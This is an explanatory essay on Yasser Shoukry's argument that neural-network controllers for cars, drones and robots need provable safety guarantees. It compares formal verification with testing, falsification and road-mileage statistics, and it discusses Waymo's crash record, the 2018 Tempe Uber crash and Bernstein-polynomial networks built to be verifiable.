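# Yasser Shoukry's argument that neural-network controllers need provable safety guarantees

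## Shoukry's case for proof

Yasser Shoukry is an electrical engineer at the University of California, Irvine, who argues that a neural network that controls a car, a drone or a robot needs a mathematical proof of safety. Testing and simulation can reveal failures, he argues, but cannot guarantee that none remain. According to his biography for *Formal Verification of End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a talk at Georgia Tech, he earned his doctorate at UCLA in 2015, taught for two years at the University of Maryland and then moved to Irvine, where he leads the Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems Lab. A cyber-physical system, such as a self-driving car, is a machine in which software controls a physical process.

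### A robot and its closed loop

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program sets from examples. It becomes a neural-network controller when it turns sensor readings, or a system's state, into commands such as steering or thrust. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, work with a simple case. A robot moves about a flat, walled area with obstacles in it. It carries a LiDAR scanner, which sends out laser beams evenly in all directions and measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each. The network takes in those measurements and puts out a command to the robot. In symbols:

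x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·f(d(x(t)))

Here x(t) is the robot's state at step t, including its position; d(x) is the LiDAR image from that state; f is the network; and the matrices A and B describe how the robot moves on its own and how it responds to a command. The state appears on both sides of the equation because each command moves the robot, which changes the LiDAR image that determines the next command. Engineers call the controller and the physical system together the closed loop. An error in one command matters partly because it changes the robot's state before the next command.

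A specification is a precise statement of what the system must do or avoid. For this robot, the specification is that its position must not lie inside an obstacle or on the boundary of the area at any step. Testing means running the network, or the whole robot, on chosen cases and checking the results. Falsification is an automated search, usually in simulation, for a case that breaks the specification. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets the specification in every case the proof covers.

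The difference between the first two and the last is logical. Even a small patch of floor contains infinitely many starting positions, and the specification has to hold from all of them. A thousand safe runs show that it holds from a thousand positions, but a single crash is enough to refute the general claim. To extend the safe results to the positions in between, an engineer would need a bound on how sharply the loop's behavior can change from one position to the next, and that bound would already be part of a proof.

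### The premises

Shoukry's reasons lie scattered over papers, talk abstracts, posters and an interview. Put in order, they make an argument with four premises.

1. Neural networks increasingly control machines that can kill. Sun and colleagues said so in 2018, naming self-driving cars, drones and smart cities and pointing to failures "leading to human fatalities". Their reference for the deaths is a Wikipedia list.
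2. These networks are complex and hard to interpret. Shoukry made the point in an interview with his university, UC Irvine's *Shoukry's Research on Safe Cyberphysical Systems Earns IEEE Early Career Award* (2021), where he noted that engineers typically treat them as black boxes.
3. What a network does to the world depends on the physics of the machine as well as on the network. This too comes from the 2021 interview.
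4. Designers cannot foresee every situation. On an undated University of Maryland page, Shoukry's Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems Lab wrote that autonomous systems "will always face new situations which the human designer failed to examine".
5. So someone must check that the networks "will always make correct (or safe) decisions", which is how Shoukry described the aim of his research in 2021.

Shoukry's case for proof depends mostly on the word "always". If the network is a black box, nobody can check it by reading it, as they might a short program. If its effect depends on the physics, checking the network alone is not enough. If designers cannot foresee every situation, no list of test cases will be complete. It is then natural to want an argument that covers cases nobody has listed.

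The four premises do not establish that a proof of safety is necessary. Someone who would be content with a car that crashes less often than human drivers do can accept all four and ask only for good statistics. The demand for "always" needs a further premise, that a low measured failure rate is not good enough.

The fourth premise is also a problem for proof, because a designer who cannot think of every situation cannot be sure that the model includes them all. (On the Maryland page, the remark introduces a different project, on machines that learn to adapt to attacks while keeping "strong theoretical guarantees".) In an undated poster for his project under CAREER, a US National Science Foundation grant, Shoukry conceded that even a formally verified system may fail in real use, because the model behind the proof differs from the real system. His objectives included "blame analysis" for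 verified systems that fail. His position is therefore weaker than the claim that a formally verified car cannot crash, and easier to defend.

### From testing to proof about the whole loop

In the introduction to their 2018 paper, Sun and colleagues go through the other methods in turn and give the fullest explanation of why they fall short.

Shoukry and his colleagues begin with research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. They write that making networks robust against these protects the learning algorithm from odd data but doesn't guarantee that the network's decisions are safe. They then turn to testing. In the work they cite, researchers look inside the network and generate test cases to maximize some measure of coverage, such as the share of the network's units that the tests have activated. High coverage gives designers confidence but guarantees nothing,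 and this testing mostly concerns the network as a component, without accounting for how its decisions affect the rest of the machine.

Falsification fixes the second of these faults. The researcher builds a simulated 3D scene, has a program vary the positions of the objects and lights and the strength of the lights, and steers the search towards scenes in which the whole system violates its specification. Sun and colleagues call testing and falsification "powerful tools" for finding rare failures. But a search that finds no failures may have missed the scenes that cause them.

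The proofs then available had the opposite weakness. They guaranteed a range for the network's output over a given set of inputs. For example, a proof might establish that the steering command never exceeds ten degrees for a certain set of LiDAR images. But whether ten degrees is safe depends on where the robot is, how fast it is moving and what it will do next. Sun and colleagues call such properties simplistic and say that they fail to capture the safety of a physical system.

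Sun and colleagues say researchers settled for them because there were no widely accepted, precise specifications of how a network should behave. It is hard to specify the right command for every possible LiDAR image, but much easier to state what people care about, which is that the robot must not hit a wall. This seems to me the best reason for moving the proof from the network to the closed loop. The advantage shrinks for a car in traffic, where driving safely involves much more than avoiding fixed obstacles.

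The 2018 paper therefore calls for analyzing the whole system, as falsification does, but with the certainty of a proof. Its method replaces the robot's continuous motion with a finite abstraction, a simplified model with finitely many regions that includes every move the original model can make. It then uses this abstraction to compute a set of starting states that can never lead to a collision.

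### From checking controllers to designing them

A proof of this kind applies to a controller that already exists. If the controller fails the check, the engineer has to train another and check again, with no assurance that the next one will do better. Sun and Shoukry (2021) start from this limitation in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, noting that verification techniques "only assess" a given controller and do not design or train a safe one.

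Sun and Shoukry also criticize the alternatives. The methods they cite for building safety into training, for instance by rewarding safe behavior, offer no provable guarantee. Safety filters correct a controller's command when it would be unsafe, but Sun and Shoukry object that many of these filters require too much computation, suit only certain kinds of controller or need particular assumptions about the system. They propose making the network correct by construction, which means designing or training it so that the result must meet the specification. They use a mathematical model of the machine to work out which controllers are safe, then restrict the network to those controllers during training.

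Sun and Shoukry guarantee that the controller is safe, but not that it reaches its goal. A safety property requires that something bad, such as hitting an obstacle, never happens, while a liveness property requires that something good, such as reaching the goal within a set time, eventually happens. A robot that never leaves its starting point can satisfy the safety property. Sun and Shoukry say that reaching the goal still depends on the training effort and the quality of the data, so the finished network needs a separate check.

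Shoukry's design agenda dates back to at least 2019, when he promised in the Georgia Tech abstract to discuss the "synthesis of certifiable end-to-end neural network architectures" alongside verification. The 2021 paper gives the reason for wanting both.

### Public trust

Shoukry also argues from the public's reaction to failures. In the UC Irvine interview, he said that, according to recent polls, rejection of these technologies grows with every failure. He said more than 75% of Americans were too afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, and 64% were afraid to share the road with one. He thinks these fears will become a lasting barrier to adoption unless engineers address them in advance. In an undated project poster, he also said that companies had gone out of business citing concerns about the safety and reliability of AI.

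He named no poll in the interview. The first figure may come from AAA, the American motoring organization, which found in a survey that 78% were afraid to ride in a self-driving car (Gajanan, *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds*, 2017). AAA's later surveys give mixed support to the idea that fear climbs with each failure. The share fell to 63%, rose to 73% in May 2018 (Insurance Journal, *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles*, 2018), and fell again to about 60% by 2025 (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). Other measures are more consistent with his claim. Gallup found in 2026 that Americans had less confidence in the safety of driverless cars than in 2018. *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that comfort with robotaxis and privately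 owned self-driving cars had declined.

The most recent similar poll on riding comes from the Pew Research Center, which surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 71% would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in one, including 43% who chose "not at all". Pew asked about comfort and AAA asked about fear, so their results can't be read as a single trend. On sharing the road, Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, report that of 8,567 adults surveyed in February and March 2026, 24.5% would feel comfortable driving alongside a self-driving car and 22% would feel comfortable walking or cycling near one. The rest include people who chose the midpoint of the scale, so their share can't be compared with Shoukry's 64% as a measure of how many people are afraid.

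Shoukry is right that Americans are still wary, but it is less clear whether a proof would reassure them. In his favor, Zhang and colleagues found that malfunction, which a proof is meant to rule out, was the most common worry at every level of automation. But Batur and Pendyala found that the strongest predictor of comfort was having ridden in a self-driving car. Nearly 72% of people who had ridden in one would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of those who had not, though people willing to try one were presumably less nervous to begin with. Three in four respondents also wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and people who had ridden in one wanted this as much as those who had not.

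### What has changed since 2019

Shoukry has repeated the core of his case almost word for word. In both the 2019 abstract and the one for a later talk at KAUST, a Saudi university, he begins with neural networks that increasingly control physical systems, calls the safety of these systems "still an understudied problem", and presents formal methods as holding "the promise" of a rigorous analysis. KAUST lists the later talk for Monday, November 28, without a year, but the evidence points to 2022, because the speaker's biography mentions an award from 2021 and November 28 has fallen on a Monday only once since then. By then, in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Shoukry had expanded the list of things to prove from safety to "safety, robustness, and fairness".

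The larger change is in the networks. His early papers deal with ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear because each unit outputs the larger of zero and its input. Verifying them is NP-hard, and in the worst cases the computing time of every known method grows explosively with network size. In a 2024 poster, Shoukry (*CAREER*) asked whether the ReLU unit could be replaced with something easier to verify, and reported proofs for networks with millions of parameters in a few seconds. He was now asking designers to make networks safe and to structure them so that safety could be proved quickly.

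In *BernBRS*, Albool and Shoukry (2026) build on such networks, whose units compute Bernstein polynomials, a family of curves that are easy to bound. They call the demand for formal guarantees in safety-critical settings "paramount", a stronger word than any in the talk abstracts. Their question is close to the one from 2018. They work backwards from an outcome, such as a fall, to the starting states that lead to it, so they can certify the other states as safe. One of their cases is Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. The other, a Bernstein copy of part of TinyBERT, is a new kind of case for Shoukry's argument about machines. TinyBERT is a small language model, which here classifies sentences as positive or negative.

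Albool and Shoukry state the limits of their proofs. The Half-Cheetah proofs hold for a linear approximation of the robot's motion, and the researchers say they offer no guarantee for the simulator or a physical robot. For TinyBERT, they proved that 6,320 of 6,321 substitute words would leave the copy's classification of a sentence unchanged. They then tested TinyBERT itself by putting each word into its sentence and running the model. The classification stayed the same for all 6,321 words, which they report as a test result, not as a guarantee.

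## What tests, simulation and road records can show

Shoukry's objection to testing is logical. However many tests a controller passes, it may still fail in a case that nobody tried. Other researchers make a statistical claim, that nobody can drive a car far enough in trials to learn whether it kills people less often than human drivers do. That claim depends on how far the cars have driven, and for driverless taxis it is already partly out of date.

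### How many miles are enough

Suppose that a fleet causes deaths at an average rate of r per mile, and that what happens in one mile has no bearing on the next. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is then (1 − r)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is tiny. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, an engineer needs a record so long that a fleet with rate r would have had only a 5% chance of achieving it. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives:

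n = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r

If the rate to beat is one death per 100 million miles, the fleet has to drive about 300 million miles without a death.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made this argument in a 2016 study for RAND, an American research institute. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) puts the distance at 275 million miles, because the death rate was then slightly above one per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would have needed more than 12 years to cover that distance. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

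The American death rate is almost the same today, so the required distance is too. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which implies 272 million miles. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, estimates a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. That would raise the distance to 294 million miles, because safer human drivers are harder to match. The full-year figure is probably the better benchmark, since the first-half estimate for 2025 (1.05) was also lower than the full-year rate.

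A car twice as safe as the human average would probably fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of driving 272 million miles without a death. After a single death, the engineer would need about 431 million miles in total to reach the same confidence.

The formula also assumes that the miles are independent, that the software stays the same and that the test conditions match later use. Real fleets break all of these assumptions. Every car runs the same program, so one fault can cause a cluster of accidents after a long period without any. Companies update their software, and strictly speaking the count goes back to zero each time, because a different controller drove the earlier miles. A clean record in dry Phoenix is little evidence of safety in snow.

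### The record of a driverless fleet

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Three months earlier the total was just over 220 million, according to Waymo (2026). RAND's 100 imaginary cars would have needed more than two years to drive the distance Waymo covered in those three months.

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same counties. It takes the human figures from police records, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts every crash its cars were in, whoever was at fault. On this comparison Waymo had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, or about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. It had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury. The reduction varies a good deal by type of crash:

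| Injury crashes by type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The company has an interest in the result, but it publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the analysis. Its methods come from peer-reviewed papers by Kusano and colleagues in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* summarizes that paper's findings, including 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, which are similar to the newer figures. The analysis scales up the injury count for human drivers, which favors Waymo, on the grounds that about 32% of injury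 crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, and says that its cars have not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. The formula above needs a count of deaths, so nobody can apply it to Waymo's record, even though the fleet's mileage by June was almost exactly the 272 million that a death-free fleet would need. Data are also sparse for some dangerous kinds of crash. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 13, and that difference could easily be chance.

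The formula's assumptions are also a problem for Waymo's record, which combines driving by all its software versions and comes from cities that get little snow. Waymo can't adjust the figures for human drivers by time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Its cars can also ask a remote human for help in confusing situations, so the record reflects the performance of the cars and their support staff together.

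Even so, a gap of 3 to 58 is too large for these problems to explain. The claim that road miles can't give enough confidence no longer holds for serious injuries on city streets in these places. It still holds for the period before the cars enter service, since Waymo gathered most of this evidence afterward. To decide whether a new version is ready for release, the company relies on a "safety case", a structured argument from design analysis and test results, and later checks that argument against the road record.

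None of this affects Shoukry's point about logic. Suppose a situation arises once in a billion miles and the car always mishandles it. There is about a three-in-four chance that Waymo's fleet has never met it. If such cars did all the driving in the United States, more than 3 trillion miles a year, the situation would arise over 3,000 times a year. Someone who cares about the average can reply that even if each of those cases killed a person, the total would be less than a tenth of the 36,640 road deaths in 2025. Waymo also cites a RAND modeling study, which found that releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. If that is right, a rule that kept self-driving cars off the road until someone had proved them safe could lead to more deaths.

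Simulation lets engineers study rare events without waiting for them. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with their driving system. The system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because people had caused all of these crashes, the exercise can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make.

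### The death in Tempe

Sun and colleagues mention fatal accidents only in passing. One such accident happened in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018. A Volvo carrying Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

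Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was doing 44 mph, but the system labeled her a vehicle. Over the next four seconds the label alternated between vehicle and unknown object, then changed to bicycle and back to unknown object. With each change, the software discarded its record of where she had been. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. As a result, it did not detect that she was walking into the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

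Uber had also programmed the system to delay emergency braking for one second, to prevent violent stops after false alarms. By the end of that second, the system could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits. In that case it was designed only to give an alert and slow the car gently, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

The delay in braking made less difference than the system's earlier errors. The system limited both how hard it could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. If it had braked as soon as it identified the danger, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Within the same limits, it could have stopped from full speed in about 42 meters, a distance the car covered in just over two seconds at that speed. A correct prediction at any time in the first three seconds after the system detected her would have left enough room to stop.

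The operator behind the wheel could have prevented the crash too. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor assessment of risks and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars the previous autumn, and it switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its driving system was in use.

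A proof about the controller would not have caught the failure if "controller" means the part that turns predicted paths into steering and braking commands. That part could have met its specification, because it received a prediction of a clear road. Seconds before the crash, it was planning to steer around a stationary object. Uber's braking rule also shows a problem with the specification. An engineer could have correctly proved that the software always waited one second before emergency braking, but the proof would not have shown that the car was safe.

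The kind of proof Shoukry wants, which covers the whole closed loop, might have done better. It would have had to cover a pedestrian crossing between intersections at night with a bicycle, and every label the perception software might assign to her. In Shoukry's 2018 robot, the LiDAR image gives exact distances to fixed obstacles, and the robot doesn't have to identify them. Nobody in Tempe had an equally precise description of how a person with a bicycle appears in a car's sensor data.

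Finding this fault did not require a proof. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. After the crash, the company changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It then simulated the accident with the new version, which braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the crash. Simulating the same scene with the old software before the accident would very probably have shown the problem. The Tempe death therefore supports Shoukry's view that engineers must examine the whole system, but it is poor evidence that testing had reached its limits.

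### Using proof to narrow the search

Shoukry's more recent work combines the two methods. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) uses proof to exclude behavior that is certainly safe, then searches the rest by falsification. Its controllers are ordinary computer programs, made of branches such as "if the speed is above 80, use this formula". The neural network instead models the physics of the machine being controlled.

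The difficulty is the number of sequences to check. A program with four branches that runs ten times in a row can take over a million different routes through its code, and a series of harmless-looking decisions can add up to an accident. RampoNN deals with these routes in groups:

1. For each branch, a solver works out the smallest and largest command that the branch can produce.
2. The network that models the physics takes in these ranges and gives the range of states that the machine could reach. The researchers assume a known limit on the network's error and widen the range by that amount at every step.
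3. A further network, built directly from the specification, turns those states into a score that is positive if the specification holds and negative if the machine violates it. The method calculates a lower and an upper bound on the score for the whole group.
4. If the lower bound is above zero, the whole group is safe and RampoNN discards it. If the bounds lie on either side of zero, it splits the group and tries again.
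5. S-TaLiRo, an existing falsification tool, searches the groups that remain uncertain at the end for an actual violation.

Tsujio and colleagues tried this on a water tank, whose level must not exceed 8 units for 30 seconds, and on a car engine, where the speed must stay below 100 mph or the engine below 4,300 revolutions per minute. They compared RampoNN with three alternatives, giving each run three hours. S-TaLiRo on its own ran out of time without finding any of the violations that take many steps to develop. An earlier method from the same group, which guides the search without calculating such bounds, found a few. A version of RampoNN with ReLU networks in place of Bernstein networks timed out without finding any violations, because its bounds were so loose that it could rule out almost nothing. RampoNN itself found the most violations and was the only method to find the engine violations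 that took ten steps to appear.

Tsujio and colleagues report that the method speeds up the discovery of violations by up to 98.27%. If that means a reduction in time, the method was nearly 58 times as fast in the best case, but they don't say in the text which case study or competitor the figure refers to. They also wrongly state that the bounds for their largest engine network enclosed a volume only 19% larger than the one they found by sampling. Their results table lists 1,901%, or about 20 times the volume. The comparison with ReLU still strongly favors their method, since a ReLU network with the same layout gave about 18,700 times the volume.

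They also used RampoNN to debug an engine controller. The first version used a single formula, and RampoNN found a violation in 40 seconds. They added a second formula to limit the speed, and in about a minute RampoNN found a new violation caused by the switch between the two. After another repair, a 17-minute run found no violations. The combination is most useful in this kind of work, because a mileage record no longer applies once the software changes, while an engineer can repeat this analysis the same afternoon.

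A RampoNN search that finds no violations is still weaker than a proof. Tsujio and colleagues call RampoNN "sound but not complete", meaning that any violation it finds is real but it may miss some. For the groups it discards, the result is a proof about the model, and is only as reliable as the assumed limit on the model's error. For the uncertain groups, it is an ordinary test result. RampoNN found no violations in the repaired controller, for example, but the code appears to be the same as in the main engine experiment, where it did find violations. The researchers don't explain the difference.

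The method also depends on the controller having few branches. The engine program has four, and a solver can work out what each one does. A ReLU network switches between formulas too, because each unit is either on or off, but a network with only 50 units has up to 2^50 (about a million billion) on/off combinations for a single step.

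## What it takes to prove a trained controller safe

With one ReLU unit instead of 50, there are only two on/off combinations, and the proof fits on a napkin. Take an invented robot on a straight track, at position x, with a wall at x = 5. At each step it moves from x to x + u, and its controller is about the smallest ReLU network possible:

u = 1 − max(0, x − 2)

Suppose the robot starts anywhere between 0 and 4. If x is at most 2, the unit is off and the next position is x + 1, which lies between 1 and 3. If x is more than 2, the unit is on, u equals 3 − x, and the next position is exactly 3. Either way, the robot ends the step between 1 and 3. Those positions are also between 0 and 4, so the same argument applies to every later step. Checking two linear pieces therefore covers infinitely many starting positions and any number of steps.

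### From a floor plan to a finite map

Sun and colleagues needed a proof of this kind for their LiDAR robot, in a 2018 preprint published the following year. Their network receives distances rather than a position, and a distance can jump when a laser beam moves past the corner of one obstacle and hits another. So they first divided the floor into regions where each beam always hits the same edge. To find the borders, they drew a line from every corner in the direction opposite to each beam, until it met an obstacle or a wall. Inside a region, the LiDAR image is a linear function of position plus a constant.

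Each state of the finite abstraction combines one region with a small range of values for the robot's other state variables, such as speed. The algorithm starts with every one-step move between regions allowed, then removes the moves it can show to be impossible. To remove a move from region A to region B, it must show that no position in A produces a LiDAR image and a command that would take the robot into B.

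Two solvers share this work. A Boolean solver, which handles only true-or-false choices, sets every ReLU unit to on or off without using the geometry. Once these settings are fixed, everything else is linear, so a convex-programming solver can check whether any position in A is consistent with them. If none is, the convex solver returns a minimal set of conflicting constraints, which might show, for example, that units 3 and 7 can't both be on in region A. The Boolean solver then skips every combination of settings that contains the same conflict. If no combinations remain, the move is impossible.

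In the last stage, the algorithm marks the regions that contain obstacles or the boundary as unsafe. It then works backward, marking every region with a remaining move into an unsafe one, until it finds no more. The unmarked regions are the safe starting regions.

Sun and colleagues prove (their Theorem 5.2) that a robot starting in one of these regions is not inside an obstacle at any later step. The abstraction includes every move the modeled robot can make, so it would include any route to a collision. It may also include impossible routes. For example, one part of A may lead into B, and a different part of B may lead into a wall. The algorithm then rejects all of A, even if no robot could make both moves in a row, so the safe set may be smaller than necessary.

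The theorem also assumes that the robot's motion is linear, its LiDAR always faces the same way, the obstacles are straight-sided and at known positions, and the distance readings are exact. It treats the robot as a point and covers its position only at each time step, so a robot that clipped a corner between two steps would still count as safe.

### What the proof costs

The geometry takes little computing time. With 298 laser beams and 12 corners, Sun and colleagues divided the floor into 142,487 regions in 87 seconds. In their results, the number of regions grows roughly with the square of the number of beams, although they describe the growth as exponential.

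The network is the expensive part. Before checking any moves, the algorithm goes through each region and works out which on/off patterns can occur there. Some of their timings, each for a single region:

| Hidden layers | Neurons | Patterns that can occur | Conflicts found | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 11 | 60 | 3 |
| 1 | 102 | 68 | 364 | 43 |
| 2 | 102 | 58 | 5,629 | 293 |
| 1 | 702 | 1,722 | 6,521 | 8,813 |
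| 3 | 62 | 45 | 72,051 | 12,620 |

For the network with 32 neurons, only 11 of the 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) on-off patterns could occur. A small number is to be expected, because within a region each first-layer neuron switches on or off along a straight line across the floor, and 32 straight lines can cut a flat area into at most 529 pieces.

Depth adds more to verification time than size does. The network with 62 neurons in three layers took longer to verify than the one with 702 neurons in a single layer, although only 45 patterns could occur in the smaller network. The solvers had to find 72,051 conflicts to rule out the other patterns.

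With the conflicts found in advance, checking a move took under a minute for 16 of the 17 networks tried and about three minutes for the other. Without them, 14 of the 17 checks ran past the one-hour limit.

But the preparation has to be repeated for every region. For a network with 82 neurons, it took about two minutes per region on average. At that rate, a floor with 111 regions would take nearly four hours, and one with 142,487 regions would take more than six months. The six-month estimate is probably too high, since smaller regions should allow fewer patterns. The 2018 preprint reports the time for each step separately and doesn't present a complete safe set for any floor plan.

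### Why ReLU networks are hard to verify

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, so faster computers would not remove the difficulty. A method that was fast on every network would also give a fast way to solve a large class of other problems, and nobody knows a fast method for those. In *DeepBern-Nets*, Khedr and Shoukry (2024) credit the NP-hardness result to a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues.

ReLU units can encode a logic puzzle. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 when none is. An engineer can build one such unit for each condition in the puzzle, add up the outputs, and use a few more units to subtract a penalty for inputs other than 0 and 1. The total equals the number of conditions only if the inputs solve the puzzle, so proving that the total always stays below that number amounts to proving that the puzzle has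 no solution.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and some kinds of network are easier to verify. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* gives algorithms whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons, both for networks with one hidden layer and for a special design called a two-level lattice. This holds only if everything else about the problem stays fixed, including the number of inputs, which is a large restriction. Straight lines cut a floor into a manageable number of pieces because a floor has two dimensions, but with ten inputs the number of pieces can grow with the tenth power of the number of neurons.

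Verifiers can avoid this search by calculating bounds, at the risk of an inconclusive answer. The simplest method passes a range of values through the network one operation at a time. For the invented robot, x lies between 0 and 4, so max(0, x − 2) lies between 0 and 2, u lies between −1 and 1, and x + u lies between −1 and 5. The true range is 1 to 3, but this calculation can't rule out hitting the wall because it doesn't account for u being low when x is high. If the engineer splits the starting positions into 0 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4, the same arithmetic gives a highest position of 4, and the proof succeeds. In a deep network, the bounds get looser with every layer, and the number of splits can also explode.

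### Networks designed for verification

Shoukry's group first tried to get better bounds for ordinary networks. *BERN-NN* (2022), which he co-wrote with Fatnassi and Yamamoto, keeps the ReLU units but bounds each one with Bernstein polynomials instead of straight lines. They report that this is faster and gives tighter bounds than α-CROWN, a leading method based on straight lines. Khedr and Shoukry then replaced the ReLU units themselves, an approach they call "Design-for-Certifiability".

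A Bernstein polynomial of degree 2, for x between 0 and 1, has the form:

p(x) = c₀(1 − x)² + 2c₁x(1 − x) + c₂x²

When x is between 0 and 1, the multipliers (1 − x)², 2x(1 − x) and x² are never negative, and they always add up to 1. So p(x) is a weighted average of the coefficients c₀, c₁ and c₂, and a verifier can use the smallest and largest coefficients as lower and upper bounds on p(x).

Suppose the coefficients are 1, 0 and 2, and the specification requires p(x) to stay above zero. The lower bound is 0, so the check fails, although the true minimum is 2/3. The verifier can then split the interval at one half. Repeatedly averaging neighboring coefficients gives 1, 0.5 and 0.75 for the left half and 0.75, 1 and 2 for the right. The lower bound is now 0.5, which completes the proof.

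In DeepBern-Nets, training adjusts the coefficients of every unit along with the network's weights. It must also track each unit's input range, because the coefficients only give valid bounds within that range. Khedr and Shoukry put the extra training time at 0.2 to 5 times the usual amount. In RampoNN, Tsujio and colleagues later used the same kind of network to model a machine's physics.

The claim that proofs take "a few seconds even for NNs with millions of parameters" comes from tests on image classifiers. The largest network tested has 1.24 million parameters and labels 54.7% of small photographs correctly. In about 4.4 seconds, the method proved for 28.6% of the test images that no change of 1/255 in each pixel value could alter a correct label. For changes twice as large, it proved this for 14.7% of the images. An attack program failed to make the network mislabel 36.7% of the images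 at that larger size, which leaves about 22% with neither a successful attack nor a proof. Standard interval bounds produced no proofs for any network tested.

Replacing the ReLU units doesn't always help. Khedr and Shoukry also trained networks specifically to be certifiable, and compared them with published results for ReLU networks of similar design. The Bernstein networks had a higher share of certified images in 13 of 24 comparisons and a lower share in 8. The largest, with up to 2.97 million parameters according to their extended 2023 preprint, did worse than its ReLU counterpart in all four comparisons.

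Only one of their experiments involves a controller. They trained a ReLU network and a Bernstein network on the same data to fly a simulated quadrotor with linear motion, and calculated the reachable set over six steps. The bounds for the Bernstein network were much tighter than those CROWN and α-CROWN gave for the ReLU network. This experiment is closer to Shoukry's original concern than the ones with photographs, though it covers only a short flight of six steps.

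### Working backward from a fall

The 2018 method finds dangerous starting states by working backward from the obstacles. Albool and Shoukry's BernBRS does the same for Bernstein networks, but it calculates two sets instead of one. States in the inner set are certain to lead to the chosen outcome, states outside the outer set are certain not to, and states between the two are undecided. If the chosen outcome is a fall, the inner set contains only states proven to lead to one.

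BernBRS encloses the network's output between two parallel linear functions. The gap between them is the sum of one term per unit, so the program can find the unit that adds most to it and split the problem at that unit. Halving a unit's input range cuts its term to about a quarter. The program can also restrict several units at once to the narrow range where almost all inputs fall. For p units this creates at most 2p + 1 pieces, whereas dividing every unit's range into three and combining the parts would create 3^p.

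Albool and Shoukry first ran 859 trials on small random networks with two inputs, where they could work out the true set on a grid, and found no errors in either set. They then tested image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters. For comparison, they adapted an existing method that uses CROWN's linear bounds and splits only the inputs, and gave it about the same computing time. In 108 runs, the adapted method found no part of the inner set, and in 105 of them it couldn't rule out any inputs.

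BernBRS did better everywhere, but its results varied widely. Albool and Shoukry trained two versions of each network. In the first, every unit's curve must rise, with a slope between 0.025 and 0.4. The second was trained with interval bounds, which should make it easier to certify. For the largest networks, the inner set covered 37–48% of the true set with the first version and only 2–14% with the second. At 2%, BernBRS left nearly everything undecided. A network with Bernstein units can therefore be hard to verify even if it was trained for certification.

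The Half-Cheetah is a simulated robot with 17 state variables and six motors, and its controller has one hidden layer of 128 units. The robot fell in 8 of 50 runs, and Albool and Shoukry analyzed five of those falls. They joined their linear approximation of the robot's motion to the controller, so that each time step became two layers of one long network. Looking back 20 steps, or one second, therefore takes 40 layers. All 200 calculations took 12.4 hours on a graphics processor.

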